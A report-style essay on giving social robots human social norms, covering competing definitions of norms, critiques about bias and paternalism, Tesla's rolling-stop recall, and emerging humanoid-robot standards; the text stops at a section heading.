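# Building Social Norms into Robots, and the Risks to Fairness and Trust

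## What social norms are, and what it means for a robot to follow them

Social norms are a group's informal rules for behavior, such as how to greet people, when to wait your turn, how loudly to talk and how close to stand. Engineers now try to build these rules into robots that work in hospitals, hotels, schools and homes, because they think robots working among people should behave in ways those people find acceptable. Researchers disagree about whether following norms makes robots fair to everyone they meet, and about how far it should lead people to trust them.

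Most of these machines are social robots, meaning physical robots designed to seem able to understand and respond to human social behaviour. Examples include Pepper, a humanoid that has led exercises in care homes, and Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia. A robot can seem to have this ability even when a hidden operator is controlling it. A factory welding arm is not a social robot, and neither is a chatbot, which has no body.

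People rely on norms to guide their actions, predict what will happen, and coordinate who does which job, according to *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (Robohub, 2015), an essay by the psychologist Bertram Malle. Norms also mark who belongs to a group. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of a gang whose members wear particular clothes and colours to signal their identity and their pride in the gang.

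### Two definitions, and a handshake

Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule of behaviour that people prefer to follow provided they believe both that most people in their reference network follow it (an empirical expectation) and that most people in that network think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). The reference network is whoever matters to the person making the choice, and its members may live far away. To "prefer" an option here means to be disposed to choose it, which can differ from liking it. For example, someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla.

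Suppose Ana joins an office where people shake hands. She would rather not, because she worries about catching colds, but she shakes every hand offered to her because she has seen her colleagues do the same and believes they would think it wrong to refuse. Her choice depends on both expectations, so she treats the handshake as a social norm. If enough of her colleagues choose on the same basis, it is a social norm of the office.

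Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions, which people follow because they want to match one another and would gain nothing by deviating. In an earlier book chapter, *The Rules We Live By* (2006), she reserves "social norm" for situations of mixed motives, in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. A handshake is therefore a convention among people who merely want to greet each other in the same way. It becomes a social norm when some of them are reluctant, as Ana is, and the others' disapproval makes them comply.

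Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, to make the idea of a conditional preference precise. In her version, both players receive 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff always defects, because defecting earns her 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and finally cooperating with a defector. She therefore cooperates when she expects the other player to cooperate and defects when she expects the other player to defect.

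Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms by people's attitudes, without reference to what people do. According to Gaus's (2014) review of their book, *Explaining Norms*, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of members hold the corresponding normative attitude and a significant proportion know this. Such an attitude might be a judgement that one must do something, or a readiness to resent those who don't. On their view, a norm is social when people justify it at least partly on the grounds that it is "the done thing". Their favourite example is the Oxford dons' rule of passing the port to the left.

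The principle in Ana's office would be that one takes an offered hand. The office has the norm if a good share of the staff believe this and a good share know that others believe it. The norm doesn't depend on Ana's motives or, more surprisingly, on whether anyone actually shakes hands. Brennan and colleagues defend that last consequence with a story about swimmers who all think one shouldn't urinate in public pools and know that the others agree, but do it anyway, each assuming that the rest comply. They hold that these swimmers have a norm. Bicchieri's definition suggests that the swimmers don't, because they hold both expectations and still choose to break the rule. Gaus doubts that such puzzles should decide between definitions. He values a definition that leads to surprising predictions that experiments then support, and he credits Bicchieri's with doing so.

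Changing the facts about the office one at a time shows what each condition contributes:

- Ana's colleagues would all shake hands whatever anyone else did or thought, simply because they find it pleasant. This is a shared habit, which Bicchieri calls a custom and compares to carrying an umbrella in the rain.
- Only Ana likes to shake hands, and she would do so even if nobody else did. That is a personal preference.
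- People shake hands because they expect others to, but nobody thinks that anyone ought to. The normative expectation has gone, and with it the social norm, on either definition.
- Everyone privately thinks that one ought to take an offered hand, but nobody knows that the others think so. Again neither definition is met: Brennan and colleagues require the shared knowledge, and Bicchieri requires a belief about what others think.
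- Everyone privately finds the custom silly but believes that the others insist on it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. For Bicchieri the social norm is in full force, since the expectations exist and people act on them. For Brennan and colleagues there is no norm, because the attitudes that everyone attributes to everyone else do not exist.

A camera in the lobby could record the same handshakes in most of these offices, which makes it difficult to infer a group's norms from its behaviour.

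In a newer account, *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) argue that a norm is created when enough members of a group have communicated to enough others that they want a behaviour to be obligatory. On the escalators of the London Underground, for example, people who stand on the left hear tutting or a pointed "excuse me". To challenge accounts based on attitudes, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a group whose members each dream, independently, that the others expect something of them, and wake up believing it. The members have all the relevant attitudes but have communicated nothing, so Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that there is only the illusion of a norm. Their view has a practical appeal for robotics because a camera and microphone might pick up communication such as tutting, but cannot directly detect attitudes. However, people can feign approval, and in the basic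 version of this account, a norm can arise even if everyone is faking their support.

None of these definitions requires a norm to be good. Bicchieri writes largely about practices she wants to end, including child marriage and female genital cutting. Survey figures for Burkina Faso in 2006 show that 72.5 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had been cut, while 11.1 per cent supported the practice. She is cautious about explaining the gap, because the surveys asked women about their own attitudes and not about what they expected of one another. Still, a practice can evidently outlast most of its support, and a robot does not act well merely by following a group's norms.

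### Laws, moral principles, safety rules and common practice

A robot that carries meals and medicines around a hospital may encounter both laws and social norms. A ban on recording patients without their consent is a law if a legislature has written it down and courts enforce it with formal penalties. If people in the hospital expect everyone to let others out of the lift before getting in, that is a social norm. Bicchieri notes that the sanctions for breaking a social norm are informal and range from gossip to ostracism, though sometimes there are none.

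A safety rule is based on preventing harm rather than on what people expect. A robot should stop its motors when its bumper touches someone's leg because it may otherwise injure them, even on a ward where nobody expects it to stop. Robohub compares such features to an electric iron that switches itself off, and calls them the simplest form of machine morality.

People also keep to moral principles regardless of what others do, but they do so out of conviction. Designers who hold as a moral principle that the robot must never deceive a frightened patient about where it is taking her will keep to it even in a hospital where the staff lie to patients every day. Bicchieri suggests identifying moral rules by looking at how people excuse a breach. Someone who defends an unfair division of money by pointing out that others are unfair too was not treating fairness as a moral rule. The same rule can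 be a moral norm for one person and a social norm for another. Breaking a social norm can also deserve moral blame, as in Testini's example of a visitor who walks into a Hindu temple without taking off his shoes.

Researchers also distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people commonly approve or disapprove of. If the hospital's staff usually keep to the left of the corridor, that is a descriptive norm, and they will find a robot that keeps left easier to pass. If they disapprove of interrupting a nurse who is counting out tablets, that is an injunctive norm, and the robot should wait until she has finished. The two kinds of norm can conflict, as when staff routinely prop open a fire door that they all think should stay shut. A robot that copied them would learn to do something they disapprove of. Bicchieri uses "descriptive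 norm" more narrowly, for behaviour that people adopt because they believe others do it, which excludes customs such as carrying umbrellas.

### How a norm gets into a machine

A robot lacks some of the reasons people have for following norms, such as avoiding colds or keeping their standing among colleagues. Southwood and Eriksson (2011) argue in *Norms and Conventions* that the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. On that view, a robot is an unusual participant because its makers or owners have to answer for its rudeness. The people around the robot hold the expectations that sustain a norm, but the norm can still be present in the machine in three ways.

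A programmer can write a social norm as a rule, such as one that makes a reception robot extend its right arm whenever a visitor reaches the desk. Anyone with access to the code can read this rule and object to it.

The robot can instead learn the norm from data, such as recordings of receptionists at work. It may also acquire norms through its planner, the software that turns a goal and an observation into a sequence of actions. The planner is now often a large language model, which has learned many human conventions from text. Robohub describes how children learn norms and suggests that robots could learn the same way. Infants notice regularities in what people do, then watch what happens when someone departs from one. A severe response indicates a strict rule, while a mild response or none indicates a convenience. Children also learn by being told. Prohibitions are hard to learn from observation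 alone, because people obey them by not doing something. For example, footage of strangers walking past each other without staring does not show whether they are following a norm against it.

Finally, design choices can imply a norm that nobody stated. Suppose the reception robot's makers mount its arm at the height of a standing adult's hand and aim its camera at face height. The robot will greet standing adults promptly, and greet people in wheelchairs late or not at all. In effect, it follows a rule about who gets a greeting, though no one wrote that rule into the code and the team may never have discussed it. A reviewer can easily miss such a norm because it doesn't appear in the written rules or the training data.

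Behaviour that matches a norm counts as compliance, whatever its origin. The match is often a matter of degree. Bicchieri discusses the Return Potential Model, which plots how much of something a person does against how much approval it earns. In her example, a man with ten dollars believes his friends will think him selfish if he gives a beggar less than four and foolish if he gives more than seven, with approval highest at six. The length of a handshake presumably has a similar curve. People may disagree about where the acceptable range ends, so a robot near the limit will satisfy some visitors and annoy others.

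A robot has normative competence if it can work out a group's norms from its members' behaviour and sanctions, and adjust to them. Compliance and competence lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Bicchieri recommends testing whether expectations drive someone's conduct by changing those expectations experimentally, or at least by asking what the person would do if most others behaved differently. A similar test for the reception robot would be to move it to an office where people greet each other with a nod, or to leave it where it is through a bad flu season. If it has only the written rule, it will keep extending its arm to people who step back, whereas a competent robot would detect the change and stop.

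Competence is much harder to build. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) reviewed the problem in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* and found no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so researchers have had to develop formal representations of norms for robots without one. The task is smaller if the robot has a narrow job. As Robohub points out, a robot that cares for elderly people needs to learn how to behave in a senior home, but it can do that work well with little idea of how to act in a kindergarten.

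## Deciding whether to give a robot social norms

Suppose a hospital patient tells the companion robot by her bed that her cancer has spread, and the robot replies in the same bright voice it uses to say good morning. Its speech recognition worked and its motors stayed within their limits. But people normally respond to such news seriously, and a robot that lacks this norm can hurt someone who is already frightened. Researchers who want to give robots social norms often argue from cases like this. Their critics agree that the robot behaved badly, but doubt that following norms reliably leads to good behavior.

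### The argument for norms

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, call the software that runs autonomous systems "ethically blind", because it decides what to do without any moral reasoning. They think a robot with social tasks needs some ability to acquire the norms of wherever it happens to be. They ask whether the world needs artificial moral agents and whether people want computers making moral decisions, but, as a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, they spend most of the book on how to design them. Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz have spelled out more of the reasons for wanting such machines. Taken together, the argument goes like this:

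1. Robots are moving into homes, hospitals and schools, where their jobs involve dealing with people.
2. People in those places rely on shared norms to predict one another and to coordinate.
3. A robot that ignores the norms will be hard to predict, and will disrupt what people are doing or upset them.
4. Safety features and scripted responses cannot prevent this, because human behaviour is too varied to script for.
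5. Robots that work among people therefore need to recognise their norms and act on them.

According to Robohub, a robot that knows the norms is easier for people to predict and can also predict people better. For example, a delivery robot that knows people step out of a lift before others step in can wait to one side of the doors.

Malle and colleagues also argue more broadly that no human community exists without norms, and that communities of people and machines therefore will not succeed without them either. This point is weaker than the rest of the argument, because people already live contentedly with machines that have no norms, such as lifts and dishwashers. It becomes more plausible when a machine takes over work that a person used to do, and *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* lists educators, medical assistants and even intimate partners among the roles that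 robots now fill.

In such roles, getting the content right may not be enough. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, imagine a robot that coldly states that a man deserves a lot of blame for hitting a child in the face. They think this could upset a human partner even if the judgement is correct, because people expect one another to show concern or outrage at such acts. The cheerful companion robot makes a similar mistake.

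The evidence on how much harm robots do by ignoring norms is mixed. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* analysed the moments when things went wrong between primary school children and a robot that played the part of their pupil. It related the trouble to the robot's violations of social norms, and classed 41 per cent of these violations as active and 59 per cent as passive. Irrelevant comments made up 44 per cent of the active violations and interruptions 33 per cent. When one child was explaining that they needed to try again, for example, the robot replied that it knew that 7 + 3 = 10. The researchers could also trace the violations to technical faults and limitations, so better speech recognition might have helped those children as much as any norm would.

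Adults notice such lapses too. For *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, researchers asked younger, middle-aged and older adults about breakdowns in conversations with robots, including a scenario in which the robot brings up pain while someone is watching television. Seven participants commented that the robot seemed unaware of norms such as when it is all right to interrupt, and three said it should have been quiet. However, a contribution to the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014) cites its own group's research suggesting that people will sometimes overlook a robot's social missteps, though it still recommends making robots aware of norms so that people will accept the robots.

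A robot's social mistakes matter more when it can physically get in people's way. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) describes a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on a curb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, to wait for a traffic light, and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to cross. The robot was following a sensible rule about waiting, but it did not account for the need to avoid waiting in the only place where somebody else can get through.

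### Norms are not the same as good conduct

Cases like these give designers a reason to avoid breaking norms, but much less reason to treat a group's norms as a standard of good behaviour. The philosophers Coggins and Steinert criticised treating norms this way in 2023. They argue that a norm is what a group expects of its members, and groups have expected terrible things. For much of US history, white Americans generally supported racial segregation and the norms that upheld it. A robot that met everyone's expectations in such a community would behave badly because it complied with those norms.

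Their seven "troubles" are bias towards one group's norms, paternalism, tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and norm change that robots themselves cause. The troubles also form a chapter of Coggins's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*.

A path of least resistance is a norm that people have rejected but keep following because changing takes effort. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company whose staff sincerely believe in treating male and female managers alike, yet still listen less carefully to the women. If the company asks them how a robot should behave, they may recommend a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders and a feminine one for a robot that helps. The robot would then reinforce a norm that its users want to be rid of. The same people might complain if the commanding robot had a feminine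 voice, without noticing that they were contradicting themselves.

The objection is stronger against some versions of the case for norms than others. The five-step argument requires only that breaking norms causes trouble, not that the norms are good. Robohub goes further, moving quickly from the importance of norms in human culture to the conclusion that people should build moral machines. It says the norms a robot should learn are "obviously, the norms of its community", which offers no protection to people whom the community treats unjustly.

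Coggins and Steinert call work on norm-compliant robots worthwhile. They suggest keeping norm catalogues up to date and discussing the norms with users, including people from marginalised groups.

Arnold and Scheutz published a short reply the same year, acknowledging that the critique deserves a fuller one. They point out that people who want to change a society also rely on norms, and that a robot that interacts with people can hardly ignore norms altogether. They also respond to critics of moral machines in general, arguing that a robot without norms is just as vulnerable to error, deception and malice as one with them. If the norms are explicit, people can at least find and criticise them.

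Little of this contradicts Coggins and Steinert, who never proposed robots without norms. A designer has to decide whether a norm deserves upholding, as Coggins and Steinert ask, and also how a robot can best uphold it, which is mostly what Arnold and Scheutz ask.

Some researchers have tried to design machines that don't follow every norm they learn. Taylor Olson, of Northwestern University, argues that a system that learns its norms only from people must "get lucky" with the people it learns from. Olson would give it moral guard rails, meaning basic moral norms that don't depend on anyone's testimony, and would test how far its conduct relies on luck. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, want agents that respect norms but depart from them when following them blindly would make things worse. Both proposals still require designers to make a moral judgement about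 which norms are basic or which outcomes are worse.

### Robots without written norms

Arnold and Scheutz argue that designers can't avoid norms by leaving them out of a robot, because norms apply in any shared space whether or not anyone has written them into the robot. If they are right, a robot without explicit norms will reflect its makers' unstated ones, as the reception robot does with its arm at a standing adult's height.

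Of the sources in this report, *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2023) gives the best evidence for this. Tanqueray spent a week observing the online 2021 conference on human–robot interaction, then interviewed three industry experts for one to two hours each. Asked which laws or guidelines informed their designs, all three could name only the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One joked that his robot had a random button because of the law and that he did not know what it was for.

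The developers had little formal guidance, so they relied on one another. One looked to the conference for ideas and tested her solutions on colleagues, more often during the pandemic, when she couldn't collect data elsewhere. If she adjusted how long the robot waits for an answer until her colleagues were comfortable, the robot would presumably suit fluent speakers who are used to robots but cut off people who need more time. The interviewees knew that their own view of society shapes what they build, and one said "there's no way to get out of that".

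Tanqueray and Larsson acknowledge that three interviews and one online conference are a small basis for a general claim. They also studied developers rather than how finished robots behave, so they identified a way unstated norms could get into a robot but did not measure how often this happens. Still, the process they describe is plausible, and it makes the idea of a neutral social robot hard to defend.

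Explicit norms aren't necessarily fairer. The same developers would probably write the catalogue of norms, with the same blind spots, and it might look more authoritative than it should.

### Following a norm and conforming to one

Malle and colleagues reserve the word "compliance" for an agent that knows people in a community follow an instruction and demand it of one another, and tries to follow it for those reasons. Many engineers would settle for behaviour that matches the instruction. Philosophers call the first following a norm and the second conforming to it.

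Two robots that fetch coffee from a hospital café might both join the end of the queue. One is programmed to stand behind the last person. The other estimates how many customers queue and how strongly they object to pushing in, and it queues because both estimates are high. Only the second robot has any normative competence, so only it would adapt if the café switched to numbered tickets.

Even the second robot may not follow the norm, depending on what following requires. Under Bicchieri's definition, it requires expectations and a preference that depends on them. If only a creature with a mind can have these, both robots merely conform to the norm. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) thought that machines able to follow moral principles were a remote prospect, and that machines able to understand them were even more remote.

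Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, gives a reason to think the gap matters most in care. On this view, the norms of good care grow out of particular relationships in which each person recognises that the other is vulnerable too. A robot can smile, soften its voice and touch a patient with synthetic skin, but it does not share that vulnerability. Respess doesn't rule out that robots will one day learn from experience much as people do, but doubts that letting them do caring work would mean they could ever care well.

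The opposite answer is based on what beliefs and preferences do. The second coffee robot has a conditional preference in Bicchieri's sense, since it is disposed to queue only while it estimates that others queue and expect it to queue. Malle and Scheutz similarly say that a robot makes a reasoned moral choice if it represents the problem, searches for relevant information, weighs it and settles on an action that it can still revise. They think most people mean little more than this by free will, so a robot doesn't need free will in any deeper sense.

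The second answer seems good enough for queues and corridors, since nobody in the café needs the robot to care about fairness. But a dying patient may well want company from someone who cares, and a robot can't provide that by estimating what other people expect. The designer of a companion robot therefore has to take Respess's objection more seriously than the designer of a coffee robot.

The difference between following and conforming also matters in practice, for example in unfamiliar situations. Arnold and Scheutz discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a machine watches people and infers what rewards would explain their behaviour. The machine can observe what people do, but not whether they must do it or simply find it worthwhile. It may also be watching someone break a rule and get away with it. Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a distracted pedestrian about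 to step in front of a truck. A person would push her out of the way, because preventing a death matters more than the norm against pushing. A machine that had never seen anyone push a stranger in the street would have no incentive to do so.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent that represents its norms explicitly can also cite them to justify what it did, even when two norms conflicted. An agent that has only learned which action to choose cannot represent the conflict, so it cannot justify its choice this way. People are quick to blame robots for violating norms, according to Malle and Scheutz, but blame will improve a robot's conduct only if the robot can take it into account next time.

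If a robot follows social norms smoothly, people may think it understands more than it does. Arnold and Scheutz want robots to have limited norm competence and to make those limits plain. A shop robot, for example, should be able to show that it can reason about spills but not about a customer who has fainted.

### Tesla's rolling stop

A robot that copies what people commonly do may break the law. In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops, which are junctions where every road in has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, covers 53,822 vehicles running a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. A car could pass through at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the driver had enabled the function, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, it had enough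 visibility, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

In the filing, Tesla describes the problem as a possible increase in the risk of collision and reports no known crashes or injuries. It does not say that it was imitating human drivers, though rolling stops are a familiar habit at quiet American junctions. It also does not mention traffic law, but rolling stops are illegal in most places, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Models Over 'Rolling Stops'* (2022). Several states let cyclists make them, but Green Car Reports knew of none that allowed cars to.

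Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. In a letter headed *Important Safety Recall*, it told owners that the function was a safety defect and that a free software update had disabled it.

Arnold and Scheutz think that the purpose of a norm can justify departing from its wording. Their example is a driver who obeys the law but misses its point by sitting at a red light, with no cross traffic, while another car is about to hit him from behind. A defender of Tesla's function could similarly argue that it respected the purpose of a stop sign, since it worked only when the car detected nobody to hit. But the driver at the light faces an emergency, and a rolling stop only saves a few seconds. Tesla also made the decision in advance for thousands of cars, rather than for one car on one occasion as a motorist does, and the roads were full of people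 who had not agreed to take part.

The case also shows an advantage of explicit norms. Tesla had written the function as a list of conditions, so the regulator could discuss them with the company, and the company could switch the function off. If the cars had learned the behavior from recordings of human drivers, engineers would probably have had more trouble finding and removing it.

In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz suggests that designers adding norms to a robot start with the law and broad principles, such as not killing or stealing, and then adapt these to the local culture. A local driving habit could then affect how a car pulls away from a stop sign, but not whether it stops.

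Self-driving cars have continued to have trouble with traffic rules since the recall. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the regulator was looking into breaches of traffic law by Tesla's new robotaxis in Austin, about a dozen cars with a human observer in the front seat. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had expanded to 15 American cities by August 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

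Waymo's faults seem to come from missing social norms, not from bad habits copied from people. Competent drivers know that a police officer's hand signal can overrule a traffic light, and a car that responds only to the lights will sometimes get this wrong. Who should be penalized is also unclear. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes police and state governments still working out how to punish the companies responsible.

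### Alternatives to building norms in

The companion robot's makers have other options, and it helps to ask what each would have done for the patient with the bad news.

Fixed safety rules are easier to test than social norms and don't vary with local custom. They would keep the robot from bumping into her or tugging on her drip, but they wouldn't prevent the harm from its cheerful voice, because that harm comes from what the reply means to her.

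Designers could give the robot a narrower role, in which it fetches water, plays music and calls a nurse, and says it can't help with anything else. The robot would then have fewer norms to learn, and Malle and colleagues add that its makers could tell it in advance which clues to the context to look for. But people don't keep to the role. A frightened patient may confide in a robot that brings her water, particularly if it has a face.

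The robot could also ask the user what to do. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot should seek clarification when a goal does not match its known duties, and the companion could ask the patient whether she would like to talk, sit quietly or see a nurse. But norms also apply to asking. People objected to a robot interrupting the television, and a patient who has just had terrible news may not want to tell a robot how to behave. Asking the user also leaves out other people affected by the robot's behavior. Tesla's rolling stop worked only if the driver had enabled it, but nobody else at the junction had a say.

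Finally, the hospital could give the robot no social role and leave the bedside to people. This option deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a robot that invites conversation makes demands on people even when it behaves perfectly. Coggins retells a journalist's story about graduate students at MIT who shared a workspace with KISMET, a robot that mimicked human facial expressions. When they worked late, they hung a curtain between themselves and the robot, because its gaze distracted them and eye contact would prompt it to interact. Coggins argues that such robots can threaten people's privacy without recording anything, since privacy includes the freedom to disengage from others.

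A robot without a face or voice still needs some norms. A plain delivery cart, for example, has to pass people in a corridor without blocking or frightening them. But the list of norms is much shorter, and most of those left concern movement, which engineers can test more easily than tact. The patient does lose whatever good the companion would have done, and if no person is available to sit with her, she may be lonelier.

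### Questions to answer before going ahead

The following questions should come before any work on a norm catalogue, because some of the answers would make the catalogue shorter or unnecessary.

- Who will meet the robot, including visitors and passers-by who never chose to, and what could a social mistake cost them? An awkward greeting in a hotel lobby matters less than a blocked ramp.
- Could a machine without a face or a voice do the job, or a social robot with fewer tasks?
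- Does a law or safety rule already cover the behaviour? If so, it should take priority over what people usually do.
- For each proposed norm, do people here think that one ought to follow it, or do they merely follow it? Would the designers defend it to the person it disadvantages most?
- Will the robot meet situations that its makers can't list in advance? If it will, matching past behaviour won't be enough, and it needs some way to work out which norm applies or to hand over to a person.
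- What will people assume that the robot understands, and how will they find out that they are wrong?
- Who can see the norms, change them and switch them off, and who answers for the robot when it breaks one?

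## Choosing whose norms the robot will follow

Suppose an office wants a polite robot at its reception desk. Someone has to draw up the norm catalogue, the list of norms the makers will program or train the robot to follow. They could ask experts, survey the people who work there, watch how those people behave, or design the robot together with the people it will affect. These methods can produce quite different catalogues for the same desk.

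### Asking experts

Consulting experts is quick and cheap. In a few afternoons, experienced receptionists could tell the makers how to greet a visitor, when to interrupt a phone call and what to do about someone who is shouting. They also remember rare situations that a week of watching would probably miss, and they can explain what a norm is for.

The people who supply a robot's norms know their own group's norms best, so they can overlook those of other groups. Coggins and Steinert imagine a western European company that compiles its receptionist robot's catalogue of norms by asking people who work in the service industry or study it. Most of these people are Christian or not religious, and they expect visitors to uncover their faces on entering a workplace. The robot therefore politely asks visitors to take off their sunglasses and scarves. Most comply without hesitation, but a Muslim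 woman who covers her face for religious reasons may feel that the robot and its owners have disrespected her. Coggins and Steinert call this norm bias. Here it is unintentional, because the people who wrote the list didn't think of her.

The article names the hijab, which doesn't fit the example because it usually covers the hair and neck but not the face. The example works for a niqab, which leaves only the eyes uncovered, a burqa, which also covers the eyes with mesh, or a surgical mask on a visitor who is having chemotherapy. A woman in a hijab would have trouble with a different rule, such as one against hats indoors. The mistake is minor, but it appears in an article about this kind of oversight, so a panel with less interest in the subject will probably make worse ones.

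Experts can also decide too much on other people's behalf. Suppose they think people shouldn't swear, so they make the robot ignore any command that contains a swear word. Coggins and Steinert call this paternalism, because the experts have decided what is good for users and left them no choice. They assume that swearing harms nobody, apart from slurs and hate speech. That seems truer at home than in a waiting room full of children, and a rule that protects bystanders isn't paternalistic towards the person swearing. But whatever its motive, the rule would make the robot ignore a hospital patient who swears in pain while telling it to fetch a nurse.

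In both examples the robot enforces a norm on other people. A robot can keep its own language clean without policing anyone else's, so its makers could avoid many problems by checking whether each entry in the catalogue governs the robot or the visitor. Some norm bias would remain. A robot that offers its hand to everyone enforces nothing, but it will embarrass visitors whose religion or culture discourages shaking hands with strangers.

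### Whom developers actually ask

Tanqueray and Larsson, who interviewed three developers and observed a robotics conference, describe how developers entering an unfamiliar field look for the person or institution that seems to be the right authority. One team that wanted to bring robots to children in hospital asked medical professionals what was needed, built a prototype and took it back to them. The team also asked children what they thought of the robot. Consulting both groups is much better than guessing, but the staff had a say in what the robot was for, while the children seem mainly to have commented on the result. One interviewee described his task as working out how the robot can "best get the information that the medical researcher wants". A robot built for that purpose may ask questions well but fail to detect when a child is tired of answering them.

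Tanqueray and Larsson explain the risk with two ideas from the book *Data Feminism*, by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. The first is that people in privileged positions find it hard to recognise forms of oppression they have never experienced. The second is that they are often "strangers in the dataset", interpreting information about communities they don't belong to. Developers at the conference shared code, so one team's idea of a polite pause could spread to robots in many other places. One presenter warned colleagues to examine borrowed solutions critically before trusting them.

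Some developers would welcome more outside direction. One interviewee wanted more lawyers in the discussion, and another contrasted her work with that of doctors, who have strict regulations to guide them. But written guidance only helps if it suits the work. A team at the conference examined BS 8611, a British standard for ethical robot design, and reported that it matched neither how roboticists work nor what users think an ethical robot would be.

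### Standards for humanoid robots

Several organisations are trying to write better guidance for humanoids, but the literature they are starting from is mostly about preventing injuries. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards or to social and ethical questions. Engineers can look up how to keep a robot from hitting someone, but not how close it can come before the person minds. No single distance would be right, because the robot's posture also matters. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid approached people with its arms in different positions, and the position affected when people wanted it to stop.

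IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has written a report on the standards humanoids will need (IEEE, 2025). According to The Robot Report, more than 60 people worked on it for over a year, and getting them to agree was the hardest part. Standards are therefore slow to make, and this report is only a roadmap for writing them.

For its chapter on human–robot interaction, the study group collected 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople, and drew on 12 interviews with non-engineers in the United States. Respondents disagreed about whether a robot should look human. Some thought it would put people at ease, and others thought it would disturb them. According to the chapter, in some cultures a robot might acceptably touch someone to prevent an injury or get through a crowd, but perhaps not for other reasons, and in some it would need to ask first or apologise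 afterwards. IEEE concludes that general-purpose humanoids must incorporate such local norms. That seems right, but interviews with 12 people in the United States can't establish the local norms of Jakarta or Lagos, so whoever deploys a robot there still has to learn them.

A working group called HRI4Humanoids is tackling social behaviour more directly. Its call for contributions, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, lists distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, sound and timing as the behaviours the group wants to cover, and asks for people with expertise in human interaction or robotics. Care-home residents have relevant experience of being touched and stared at, but they might not think that description includes them. The IEEE Standards Association's *Call for Participation* invites people to join another group, which is writing a recommended practice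 on "compliance by design" for socially assistive robots, including ways to measure the robots' behaviour and assess their risks.

Standards can also cover how researchers record behaviour, without fixing what counts as polite. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) proposes a common format for data on gaze, gesture, proximity, turn-taking and people's responses. If the format also included where an interaction took place and who was involved, developers could at least check whether all their examples of a "normal" greeting came from one country.

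China is planning standards on a larger scale. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from the industry ministry that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, some of them on ethics and social impact. The science ministry has separately issued guidelines for research and development. It includes fairness, inclusiveness and accessibility among the principles and tells developers not to hide that a robot is a robot, according to People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

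On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the standard would require a robot to keep reminding people what it is, get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a one-click switch that turns off its emotional mode. It would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship and ban robots from encouraging emotional dependence. The ministry accepted public comments from 3 to 9 December, which gave people outside the industry little time to hear about the plan and respond.

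These proposals raise a more serious issue of paternalism than swearing does. According to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026), the ministry says it is worried that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens human dignity. But some people clearly want such bonds. *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (China Daily, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the manufacturer UBTech had more than 13,361 pre-orders for a line of humanoids that it markets for emotional companionship. Unlike an off switch, a limit on companionship takes the decision away from the user. The ban on encouraging dependence is easier to defend, since it mainly restrains the company, which may profit from customers who can't do without its product.

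Industry bodies, rather than governments, may set the rules. China Daily describes a July initiative on companion humanoids in which two Chinese industry bodies urged companies to practise "technology for good". Such groups know what manufacturers can build, but they also have a reason to choose norms that manufacturers can follow cheaply.

### Surveying ordinary people

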